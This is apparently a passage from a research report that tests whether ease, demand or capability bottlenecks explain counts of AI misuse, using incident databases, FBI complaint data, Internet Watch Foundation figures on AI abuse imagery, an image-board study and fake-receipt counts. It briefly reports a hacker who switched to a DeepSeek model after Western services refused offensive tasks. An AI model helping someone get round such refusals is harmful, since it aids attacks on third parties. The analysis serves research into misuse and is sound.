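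Press reports also tend not to name the AI tool used. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. An analyst who does not know which model an offender used cannot check how well it did the task.

A company that runs a chatbot can see attempts that never reach the news, including failed ones. But its list of banned accounts will overstate whatever its investigators look for hardest, and may count a person with five accounts five times. The list also leaves out everyone who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model at home or escaped detection. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, for instance, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify.

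The press data contain only three cyberattack entries, compared with those 832 accounts, which gives some idea of how much a newspaper search can miss. The comparison is rough, because the accounts date from March 2025 to March 2026, when models were much better at hacking, and an account is not the same as an attack. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of reported AI-assisted attacks, allows a fairer comparison. It lists 80 attacks from all sources for the whole of 2025, about a tenth of the number of accounts that one company studied over a largely overlapping period.

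The ledger also suggests that the press data were not badly wrong about 2023. Only 11 of its attacks date from the months that Marchal and colleagues covered. Six involve a cloned voice or a faked face, and Marchal and colleagues would presumably have classed most of these as fraud. The other five involve hacking groups that used ChatGPT. So AI-assisted hacking was probably uncommon then as well as underreported, though a ledger of published reports can't show how many attacks went unnoticed.

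Hotlines and complaint centres hear from victims whom no journalist would write about. They may receive dozens of reports about a single image, and a publicity campaign can increase the number of reports without any change in offending. They don't hear from people who are too ashamed to call or who never learn that they are victims. Callers also can't always tell whether the offender used AI, especially when the result is an ordinary-looking email.

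Forum requests for others to make something come closest to a record of demand, because they appear whether or not anyone can deliver. They overstate demand because posting one takes almost no effort, and some people post the same request repeatedly or as a joke. They also leave out requests sent in private messages and, more importantly, everyone who can already do the job alone. When a new app makes an act easy, requests for help may therefore fall while the act becomes more common.

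### Cases against losses

In ordinary cybercrime, the number of cases can be a poor measure of harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than for any other crime, and 72,984 about investment fraud (IC3, 2026). But investment fraud cost its victims $8.6 billion, by far the largest recorded loss. Phishing was not among the ten costliest crimes, so it cost victims less than the $282 million lost to the tenth.

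| | Share of complaints | Share of losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 19% | under 1.4% | under $1,500 |
| Investment fraud | 7% | 41% | about $118,000 |

These figures understate what phishing contributes, because a phishing message is often the first step towards a loss that victims report as something else.

The same center now counts complaints that refer to AI separately. PPC Land, a news site, reports 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. They make up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses, so the average AI-related complaint involves about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. AI may make fraud more lucrative, or victims may be more likely to notice AI when the fraud is large. Someone who loses a fortune to a fake video of a celebrity will mention the video, but someone who loses $200 to a text message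 is unlikely to know that a chatbot wrote it.

Marchal and colleagues' collection has the same problem on a smaller scale. In one of its 191 cases, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues, yet that case counts the same as a spam website. Sexual images can't be measured in money, and even counting cases is awkward. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. The AI Incident Database merges reports about the same event, so it could record all of those images as one incident.

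Ease may explain how many cases of misuse occur, while demand may explain how much money is taken. Acts that need little money or skill are attempted very often and so make up most cases, but most of the money goes to the few schemes with a large payoff. Most cases can therefore be low-skill even if most of the harm comes from offenders who chose a difficult act because it paid well.

### What the 2025 and 2026 counts add

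Later counts use different categories from Marchal and colleagues, so any comparison is loose. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), for instance, sorts public incident reports by 41 harms and 14 kinds of failure. The AI Incident Database gives the longest run of recent figures. Its roundups include accidents, such as a navigation system that sent a bus into a low bridge, as well as misuse:

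| Entries added | All entries | Scams | Political manipulation | Sexual images | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 25 | 12 | up to 11 |

The last figure is an upper limit because Atherton groups cyberattacks with AI agents that malfunctioned.

Faking people is still the most common method. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found fake audio, video or images in 179 of the database's 346 incidents for 2025. Of the 132 frauds among them, 107 used deepfakes. Attacks on models also still seem to be rare in incident records. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and found mostly unreliable outputs and bias, whereas academic work often concentrates on adversarial attacks.

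Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the 2023–24 data, but scams lead in both 2026 batches, and would lead by much more in the second without the Kosovo search. Atherton had already found impersonation for profit to be the largest thread in the batch that ended in January 2026. Booth writes that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use as a whole have risen eightfold since 2022. Cyberattacks make up a larger share than before, at five of the 109 entries that Atherton describes for the spring. The separate hacking ledger lists five attacks in 2023 and 177 in 2026 by mid-November.

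Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. In a tracker at MIT, malicious actors also account for the most incidents, chiefly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved. But the tracker applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database, which Booth and Cybernews also rely on. If journalists cover deepfakes more readily than other misuse, all of these counts will overstate how common deepfakes are.

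Growing press attention also inflates the trend. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater scrutiny of AI, and the OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as coverage of them has grown. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that coverage of some themes rises while coverage of others declines or comes and goes. A fall in reports of AI misinformation could therefore reflect less interest among propagandists or among editors.

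The growth in hacking is harder to explain by press attention alone, because the rise was thirty-fold in under three years and models became far better at writing and running code over the same period. That timing fits the ease and bottleneck views, but it doesn't show how many of those attackers would have broken in anyway with older tools.

### Designs that can separate ease from demand

Before-and-after comparisons can answer that last question if they count every offence, with or without AI, and include a group that the new capability should not affect. For example, when image generators become able to produce readable receipts, auditors could compare companies that accept a photograph of the receipt with companies that also match every claim to a card statement. Each year, they would check 10,000 randomly chosen claims from each group, so that the count doesn't depend on which cases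 somebody happened to notice.

| False claims per 10,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Photograph and card statement | 40 | 50 | +10 |

The rise of 10 in the stricter companies reflects whatever else changed that year, such as a squeeze on wages. If the other companies would otherwise have seen the same rise, the better images caused about 70 of their 80 extra false claims. If employees had only switched from photo editors to AI, false claims would have risen by about the same amount in both groups. The auditors would also need data from several earlier years to distinguish ease from a bottleneck, because they would have to see whether false claims rose gradually or suddenly. The method fails if companies tighten their checks because they have read about AI receipts.

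Counts of misuse leave out what people wanted but didn't get, which can be measured by comparing requests with fulfilled requests. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 requests for fake profile pictures and 5,000 for fake bank statements, and its members fulfil 900 and 50 of them. Profile pictures make up 95% of the finished work, so a count of misuse would suggest that hardly anyone wants fake bank statements, even though they drew five times as many requests. If a better model then raises the number of fulfilled bank statements to 4,000 while requests stay at 5,000, lack of capability had been limiting the supply. If requests jump to 50,000, the model has probably also created new demand.

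AI companies could estimate demand for misuse from the prompts that their models refuse or fail to carry out. But these requests would understate demand for things that seem impossible, because people mostly ask for what they think they can get. A thief who believes that no chatbot can forge a bank statement won't ask one to try.

When the same attackers try several models, demand stays roughly constant while ease varies. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises one such case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to scan and break into systems, while Western AI services refused the offensive tasks. The refusals affected which tool the hacker used but did not prevent the attacks, as the demand view predicts.

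A single case can't show whether refusals stop misuse or just move it, especially a case that became known because the attacker succeeded. A would-be hacker who gave up after the same refusals would not have made the news. A fair test would take everyone one company refused or banned, say 100 people, and count how many turned up elsewhere. If 90 did, refusals would mostly move misuse around, and if 10 did, a little extra difficulty would have stopped most of them. No company can do this alone, because it can't see where people go after they leave. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the industry pool anonymised data, as airlines do for safety incidents. The pooled data could support this test if researchers could link one person's accounts at different companies. It would still miss people who moved to an open-weight model on their own computer.

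## Sexual images and video: what changed when generators improved

Sexual imagery made without consent allows a rough version of two of these designs, the before-and-after comparison and the comparison of requests with fulfilled requests. People wanted such imagery long before generative AI existed, and generators could produce realistic still images well before realistic video. If that gap in capability was limiting misuse, the number of videos should have jumped when it closed. Still images can serve as the comparison group.

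The most useful figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. UK law treats a realistic AI-generated image the same as a photograph, so IWF analysts assess both under the same rules. They record cartoons and other unrealistic images separately.

### Thirteen videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025

IWF analysts first encountered AI-generated abuse videos in early 2024. The first fully synthetic one was of low quality, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, and they found only 13 videos in the whole of that year. In 2025 they found 3,443. The table takes its 2024 totals from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* and its 2025 totals from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*:

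| Realistic AI material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |

The image figure for 2024 is the total minus the 13 videos. A later two-year total from the IWF implies 56 fewer items for 2024, which barely changes the comparison.

The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (January 2026) put the rise in videos at 26,362%, using a slightly lower preliminary count. The percentage means little because the 2024 base was so small that one more page with 13 videos on it would have halved the figure. Video's rise from almost nothing to 43% of the AI material that analysts found is more informative.

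The number of videos rose abruptly in the first half of 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reports two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves 11 for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025.

The jump roughly coincides with better tools. Developers released several open-weight video generators in 2025, and the IWF observes that offenders took them up immediately. These releases probably mattered more than improvements in companies' own video services, because a company can refuse a request and ban the person who made it. Companies do not always do so, as the Grok episode shows. Half-yearly counts cannot show whether the rise began before or after any particular release.

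A surge in demand is unlikely to explain the increase in AI-generated videos. Offenders were already sharing videos made without AI, and their interest in video is unlikely to have grown a hundredfold from one half-year to the next. The IWF still found about 60,000 videos made without AI in 2025, and AI-generated videos made up only 5% of the total.

It is harder to tell whether ease or a bottleneck explains the rise, because a sudden improvement in the tools would produce a sudden rise in misuse either way. The better evidence for a bottleneck comes from 2024, the year before the jump. Poor video generation already existed then, and if misuse grew a little with every improvement, analysts should have found more than 13 videos. That count excludes videos too crude to qualify as realistic, but the IWF describes the number of AI videos in 2024, realistic and unrealistic, as small.

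### Whether images fell because video rose

The number of AI images fell by about a third in the year that AI video grew sharply. The IWF suggests that people who made still images may have moved to video. Its analysts report seeing this shift, but the IWF does not record it. The combined total of images and videos rose by only 14%, so it seems that the amount of activity stayed fairly constant while its form changed.

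That reading depends heavily on a few large collections. Each report concerns one web address or one child's submission, and the IWF's *Types of Reports* explains that an address may hold a single item or thousands. The average report of realistic AI material contained about 37 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so analysts found AI material in many more places but, on average, less of it in each. The number of images fell by fewer than 2,500, and a single large page could account for that fall.

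In the total of 8,029, a video also counts the same as an image, which makes the total a doubtful measure of harm. The IWF grades criminal material in three categories of severity. In 2025 its analysts placed 65% of AI videos in the most severe category, compared with 23% of AI images. A shift from images to video could therefore increase harm considerably even if the number of items hardly changed.

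The figures for 2026 make a lasting switch to video look less likely. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts assessed 6,310 AI images in the first six months of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF's annual figure is 4,586, an unexplained difference but too small to matter here.) The average for six months was about 3,500 images in 2024 and 2,300 in 2025, so the number of images is now higher than it was before the fall.

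We would not expect this if producers had given up still images for video. Perhaps they now make both, or new people have started to make images, or the 2025 figure was low only because of which pages analysts happened to find. The 2026 figures cover only still images, so they do not show whether video continued to grow. They do not contradict the earlier jump in video, but they remove most of the reason to think that it came at the expense of images.

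After the first half of 2026, the fall in the number of images during 2025 looks more like an interruption than a trend. Image generators became more realistic and easier to use in 2025, so the ease view predicts a rise that year, and a lasting fall would have been a good argument against it.

### More searching and different labels

The IWF finds more when its analysts search more. According to its *Where Our Reports Come From*, analysts' own searches led to 287,152 of the reports they acted on in 2025, about 92% of all the reports they confirmed. The IWF (2026) warns that its findings do not measure how common the material is worldwide.

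But the IWF's overall activity grew far too slowly to explain the increase in videos. Its analysts assessed 6% more reports in 2025 than in 2024 and confirmed 7% more. They already knew where to find AI material in 2024, when they found about 7,050 realistic AI images but only 13 videos, or roughly one video in every 540 items. More searching of the same kind would have turned up more images as well as more videos.

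A change in what analysts searched for is harder to rule out. If they spent less time on pages of still images and more on pages of video, the image count would fall and the video count would rise, as happened in 2025. The IWF says that its video total depends partly on where analysts look. But such a change could explain most of the increase only if analysts had missed thousands of realistic AI videos in 2024, when the technology was much worse.

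Reports from children provide a check on the 2026 figures that does not depend on searching. The IWF and the charity Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports involved illegal imagery.

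The rise in 2026 was probably real, but these reports can't show how large it was. The "fake" label covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Use of the service had also already grown by at least half in 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the service. Children have only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the jump in video.

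Changes in labelling could also distort the trend. In 2024, analysts recorded an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested this. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) describes other grounds in its account of the 2025 figures, including obvious mistakes in the image and a victim's statement. A broader rule might have added some videos, but it would also have added images, and the number of images fell.

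Labelling is a more plausible explanation for the fall in images. Better generators make fewer errors, so analysts will mistake more AI images for photographs. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that in 2025 its analysts could no longer rely on the polished look that used to give such images away. They recorded 449,298 criminal images that year. If one in 180 of these was an AI image mistaken for a photograph, that would account for the entire fall. A hotline's count of AI images could therefore fall because generators had improved.

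### Requests and answers on an image board

The IWF's totals, like other counts of misuse, leave out unmet demand. The IWF tentatively suggests that the mix of AI material partly reflects what generators can render convincingly, and observes that people request a wider range.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, measured requests directly in a different setting. They collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a section of an anonymous image board where users ask others for sexual images of real people. Those with the necessary tools and skills, whom the researchers call providers, choose which requests to answer. Automated classifiers picked out the requests, sorted them by whether the target was a celebrity, and searched the same discussion for an image or video of that person:

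| Target | Requests | Share of requests | Answered | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 4,261 | 25.25% | 1,074 | 25.21% |
| Other people | 12,615 | 74.75% | 2,740 | 21.72% |
| All | 16,876 | 100% | 3,814 | 22.60% |

Requests measure demand and answers measure supply, because each answer takes someone with a suitable tool, time and the willingness to use them. The ratio between the two shows whether the things people request most are also the things providers can most easily deliver.

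Older tools needed many photographs of the target, which made celebrities much easier to fake than anyone else. On this board, providers answered requests for celebrities at a rate only 3.5 percentage points higher than requests for other people. If the need for photographs were still the bottleneck, they would have answered a good share of the celebrity requests and almost none of the others. Answering all requests at the celebrity rate would have added about 440 answers and raised the share that concerned other people from 72% to 75%. Differences in supply therefore hardly affect who appears in the answers, and most victims on this board are non-celebrities because most requests are for non-celebrities.

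This is the clearest evidence so far for the demand view, although it concerns who is targeted rather than how much misuse occurs. It is consistent with the video figures, because a capability gap can keep a type of misuse rare until the gap closes. Once the gap has closed for every potential target, demand determines who is targeted.

The answer rates are approximate. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because face recognition misses some matches and answers sent in private would not appear. Celebrities also turn up in many discussions, so some requests for them will seem to have been answered by images posted for another reason, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. But the method for recognising celebrities was right only 88% of the time in a test on 100 images, and mixing up the two groups makes their rates look more alike. Neither error seems large enough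 to hide a real tenfold difference.

Providers' preferences also complicate the comparison. Some announce that they will accept only requests for people who are not celebrities. If non-celebrities were still harder to fake, this preference could partly offset the difficulty and leave similar answer rates for the two groups. These announcements presumably also raise the share of requests for non-celebrities, since people have little reason to request what a provider has ruled out.

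Demand on the board also depends partly on supply. Requests peaked when the most active provider opened new discussions, and active providers had started the five discussions with the most requests. Some people evidently ask because someone is offering, as one would expect from Wortley's objection to the rational choice approach. The 16,876 figure therefore includes some demand that providers helped create.

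More than three-quarters of the requests received no visible answer. Ready-made services now do the same job for people without any skill, and some requesters may have gone on to use one. But many preferred to ask a stranger and wait, which suggests that even small costs or inconveniences still put people off and lends some support to the ease view.

Cui and colleagues also argue that victims have changed over time, partly because tools have become easier to use. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets in the 24,105 images and videos they identified, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. However, one of the main earlier studies covered a marketplace whose rules allowed only celebrity targets, and another covered public collections of models, whose makers gain more attention by choosing famous people. Without earlier figures from the same board, there is no way to tell how much of the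 difference comes from better tools and how much from studying different sites.

The difference between requests and finished material is more reliable, because both come from the same board and the same weeks. Three-quarters of the requests were for non-celebrities, but only 56% of the finished items showed them. Users also post items that nobody requested, and these must show celebrities more often. Counting only the finished items would underestimate how many people want images of someone who isn't famous.

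The board also gives some support to the IWF's video figures. Video made up 34% of the items, and the researchers had collected every file in the discussions rather than searching for video. They attribute two-thirds of the videos to a single family of open-weight models. This was a different community with mostly different material, and there is no count from before 2025. Still, it is unlikely that video became common there while the rise at the IWF came only from how analysts searched.

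Images remain more common than videos on the board, probably because they are cheaper. Cui and colleagues calculate that with one recent series of models, a short clip costs about 17 times as much to generate as an image. If each video in the IWF's figures counted as 17 images, there would be nearly nine times as much AI material from 2025 as from 2024, instead of 14% more. The ratio is only a rough guide to what offenders spend, since many run the models on their own computers, but the apparent growth depends heavily on whether a video counts the same as an image.

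### How much a few producers can account for

A small number of people could be responsible for much of these totals. On the image board, 61 providers who used a name and posted at least five items accounted for 21% of all the material, and the ten most active for nearly 14%. The true concentration may be higher, because 91% of posts were anonymous and the same person may have written many of them.

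The most active provider posted 780 images and videos in 41 days. At that pace, one person would reach 3,443, the IWF's total for AI videos in 2025, in about six months. We can therefore infer very little from the IWF's figure about how many people make such videos. The number of reports rose from 193 to 491. It is harder for one person to inflate, because nearly every report concerns a separate web address. But one producer can post in many places, and other people can copy the material to more.

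Even if prolific producers made many of the videos, a change in capability is still needed to explain the increase. People who made AI images in large numbers were already active in 2024, but analysts found only 13 AI videos that year. Something must have enabled these people, or others like them, to make thousands the following year.

Who made the new videos affects what kind of change it was. On the ease view, better tools matter mainly because they bring in people who would never have made the effort before. If a few experienced producers made most of the new videos, the tools mainly allowed existing offenders to do what they already wanted to do. The IWF describes both kinds of offender. Some services now require no expertise, but its analysts also see many items made with methods that can take months to learn, and people who practise for that long have not chosen the act because it is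 easy.

Euronews reports a similar division, in which almost anyone can make simple material while a few well-known creators make the longer videos. Users thanked one of them more than 3,000 times for a single video. The people who want such material can evidently far outnumber those able to make it, so a tool that helps only a few skilled producers may still meet a lot of demand.

Skilled producers also make it easier for others to produce this material. Of the 61 providers on the image board, 17 gave technical advice to other users. The skill required therefore fell partly because offenders taught one another, and it could have kept falling for some time even if the models had stopped improving.

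## Forged documents and impersonation of real people

Employees now submit AI-generated receipts, and expense software companies have counted some of them. These counts make it possible to compare misuse before and after the capability gap closed, as with abuse videos, but the date it closed is clearer for receipts.

### How generators learned to letter a receipt

Liu and colleagues traced misspelled lettering in generated images to text encoders that never received individual letters. They found that T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, could spell only 66% of the most common English words. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99% of them correctly, though it did not receive individual letters either. A large enough model evidently learns spelling from ordinary text, but in 2022 a model of that size was impractical as one component of an image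 generator.

A receipt also needs a correct layout. According to *UltraText Bench*, generators must divide their capacity between the overall composition and many small character shapes, so text spread over several parts of a picture is harder to generate than text on a single sign.

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had previously relied on a separate generator, DALL-E. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) presents accurate lettering as a main advance and says that OpenAI trained the model on images and text together. Users could also correct a picture by asking for changes in conversation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a large language model would already be able to spell, but OpenAI did not say which change fixed the lettering. According to the announcement, free users had access from the first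 day.

Some accounts date this change to 2024. *Expenses fraud* (2025), published by the accountancy body ICAEW, links a sharp rise in false receipts to the launch of GPT-4o "last year". OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 with impressive sample images, but it released the image feature more than ten months later, as Willison points out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). The date matters because if the feature had been available since May 2024, employees would have ignored it for most of a year, and it would be hard to argue that poor lettering had held them back.

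The gap did not close completely in March 2025. *UltraText Bench* includes several generations of models, and its English scores show how much depended on the length of the text:

| Model | About 490 characters | About 2,390 characters |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (open-weight, 2024) | 18 | 9 |
| GPT Image 1 | 76 | 38 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 97 | 77 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open-weight) | 87 | 43 |

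The scores are ratings out of 100 by another AI model, not percentages of correct characters. Most receipts are closer to the shorter length, at which the open-weight Qwen model beats GPT Image 1, the earliest OpenAI generator in the test. The gap has therefore closed for restaurant bills, even for people who run a model on their own computer, but it is still open for dense contracts.

*Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, is less optimistic and still ranks lettering as the weakest ability of nearly all models. It cites leading systems that get 83% to 87% of words right when a picture contains several pieces of text. At 85%, a 40-word receipt would be perfect about once in 670 attempts if errors were independent. But a forger can ask the model to correct the wrong words, and an accounts department may not notice a misspelled item.

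### From none to 71% of the fakes that AppZen caught

AppZen sells software that checks expense claims for large companies. Its figures for AI-generated receipts, as a share of the fraudulent documents it caught, come from PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* (2025) and PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026):

| Month | AI share of fraudulent documents |
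|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0% |
| September 2025 | about 14% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |

Over those 14 months, AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in claims. That averages about $100 per receipt, two receipts per employee and $850 per company. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives a median of around $32 per receipt. A few people raised the average. CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* mentions one employee who submitted 45 fakes and another whose fakes came to $12,900, almost 9% of the total if both figures come from the same data.

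The middle of the series is uncertain. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), a New York Times article from early September 2025, puts AppZen's AI share at about 30%, about twice the table's 14% for the same month. The 30% refers to fraudulent receipts and the 14% to fraudulent documents, which may include invoices. That could explain the difference, but this is only a guess.

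AppZen also benefits commercially if the problem looks large, and it can count only the fakes it detects. Its chief executive, Anant Kale, told the New York Times that the company started work on a detector for chatbot receipts after seeing instructions on social media for making them. Some early fakes probably got through, so part of the later rise may reflect a better detector. The rise itself is still hard to doubt, because chatbots produced none of the fakes AppZen detected in March 2025 and most of those it detected 14 months later.

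### New fraud or a replacement for templates

People could already get false receipts before the gap closed, generally by using templates from specialised websites (Gaetano, 2026, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*). AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* puts the output of the four largest sites at over 3.5 million receipts in six months, but nobody knows how many were submitted to employers. Demand was also high before the new generator. *Can you spot a financial fake* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud and another 15% had considered it.

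The best evidence on whether AI added to the total is a single number in The Star's article. By September 2025 AppZen was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts of all kinds than in May 2024. If it caught 100 in the earlier period, all made without AI, it caught 130 in the later one. The two competing AI shares divide those 130 differently:

| | Made with AI | Made by other means |
|---|---|---|
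| May 2024 | 0 | 100 |
| September 2025, if the AI share was 30% | 39 | 91 |
| September 2025, if the AI share was 14% | 18 | 112 |

If the higher share is right, nine of the AI fakes replaced older ones and 30 were additional. If the lower share is right, fakes made by other means also increased, so something besides AI must have raised the count. AppZen may have gained customers or improved its detection, and some of the increase may have come before March 2025. The 30% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the new fraud than an estimate of it.

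By May 2026, AppZen was catching 242 AI-generated fakes for every 100 made by other methods. If the older methods had stayed at their 2024 level, the total number of fakes caught would have more than tripled. Accounts of the 2026 figures instead describe a change of method, and CTMfile writes that AI is replacing other tools. Much of the later rise in AI fakes probably came from forgers switching from older methods.

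Kunal Verma, AppZen's technology chief, also told CTMfile that fake receipts remain "an extremely small percentage" of all submitted receipts. Other sellers give similar figures. Expensify detects hundreds of AI-generated receipts a month among millions, and SAP Concur's auditing tool flags about 1% of receipts as possibly AI-generated. Free software can now make a convincing receipt in under a minute. If effort had been the main thing keeping employees honest, there should be far more fraud than this, unless most of it goes undetected.

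AI fakes average about $100 and template fakes $182, which gives the ease view some support. PYMNTS suggests that employees choose small amounts to stay below the limit at which a person reviews the claim. But companies had such limits before AI fakes, so the limits alone don't explain the difference. The lower cost and effort of AI fakes do explain it, because someone who has to pay a website and fill in a form won't bother for a $15 lunch, but might if the receipt takes one sentence to request. So AI may have added many small false claims while mostly replacing the tools behind the larger ones.

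A survey by Emburse, another seller of expense software, suggests much wider use. Of its American respondents, 40% had made a fake receipt with AI: 19% for a purchase that never happened, 15% to inflate a real one and 6% to replace a lost receipt. By contrast, AppZen caught an average of four employees per company, though its customers include one of the ten largest American firms. Either nearly all offenders escape detection or the survey greatly overstates how common they are. About half of the American respondents had also paid overdraft fees, late charges or card interest while waiting for reimbursement, a motive that has nothing to do with AI.

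### Identity documents and other checks on the sellers' story

People with no commercial stake disagree about how much has changed. Mason Wilder, research director at the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, has heard from members that AI is increasing the volume of expense fraud. Ian Pay, who leads ICAEW's work on data analytics, has "yet to see" an AI receipt that would fool him. Neither bases his view on a count of cases. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews incidents, experiments and company data up to October 2026 and concludes that public reporting cannot measure how common misuse of current image generators is.

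Wu and colleagues cite the identity verification company Entrust, which found that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Forgers had therefore moved to digital methods before ChatGPT could generate a receipt with readable text. Entrust did not separate forgeries made with AI from those made with ordinary editing software, and it also sells fraud protection.

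Image generators may have been of little use to forgers of identity documents. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several public models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana. They reproduced the general look of a document but not the details produced by its manufacture, such as the texture of laser engraving or the glitter of iridescent ink. Underground services seem to avoid the problem by inserting new names and portraits into templates of real documents. Files from one service, VerifTools, contain traces of standard image-editing software. Another, OnlyFake, advertises "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspects it too relies mainly on templates.

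Vinogradov judged selected examples as a document expert would, but did not submit them to a working identity check. Media reports describe OnlyFake documents passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, so a forgery that would fail laboratory examination can still be accepted when uploaded. Editing an existing image can also avoid the difficulty Vinogradov found, because the edited image can keep most of the original's texture. Wu and colleagues describe tests in April 2026 in which Chinese journalists had chatbots change the portrait, name and date on images of identity documents. The tests show that such edits are possible, but they do not show that forgers have stopped using templates.

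### Voices and faces

Cloned voices were useful to criminals years before generated receipts were. In 2019, according to Vinogradov, fraudsters used AI software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000. By 2023, audio was the leading medium for impersonation, which was the most common tactic in the press reports that Marchal and colleagues analyzed.

Face replacement in live calls took longer to develop because the software has to follow every movement without a visible delay. In June 2022, the FBI warned about applicants using deepfakes in remote job interviews, noting that their lips did not always match their speech and that coughs and sneezes were out of sync with the video. Neither gap has as clear a closing date as the gap in lettering, which makes a before-and-after test much harder.

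The demand is easier to establish from older kinds of fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pretend to be an executive or a supplier and ask an employee to send money. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded losses of $3 billion from this fraud in 2025. Fake technical or customer support took another $2.1 billion, romance and confidence fraud $929 million, and impersonation of government officials $797.9 million. Together these four frauds, which usually depend on a false identity, cost victims about $6.8 billion.

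AI accounts for very little of that sum in the official figures. The $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 covers every kind of fraud, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of it came from investment scams, which leaves $261 million for everything else. Even if all of that $261 million was lost to the four impersonation frauds, AI would account for less than 4% of their losses.

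The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low, and they almost certainly are for cloned voices, which victims may not recognise as fake. But true AI-related losses outside investment fraud would have to be 13 times the recorded amount to reach half of the $6.8 billion. Most of these offenders evidently still rely on emails, other written messages and phone calls without cloned voices.

In investment scams, by contrast, AI-related complaints account for about 7% of losses. The methods the FBI describes include fake videos of public figures, cloned voices, invented profiles and fake identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A fake video of a famous investor can reach thousands of people at once, whereas an imitation of a company's manager is useful only against that company. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately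 in its 2025 report, published in April 2026, so there is no earlier figure to show growth. Official totals for 2026 are still some months away. Cases have continued, including a 2026 scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram that combined cloned executives' voices with fake message threads.

### One video call and 1,471 receipts

In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud against the local office of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup. An employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call where all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

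The case fits the bottleneck view well. The message alone had failed, and the call persuaded the employee because seeing and hearing colleagues seemed a reliable check. But the fraudsters may not have needed live face replacement, since police believed they had downloaded videos of the staff in advance and added false voices. If so, the fraudsters worked around the gap by arranging a call in which the fake colleagues gave instructions and had little need to answer questions.

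The contrast with the receipts is extreme:

| | Cases | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI receipts that AppZen caught in 14 months | 1,471 | $148,143 | about $100 |
| Hong Kong video call | 1 | about $25 million | about $25 million |

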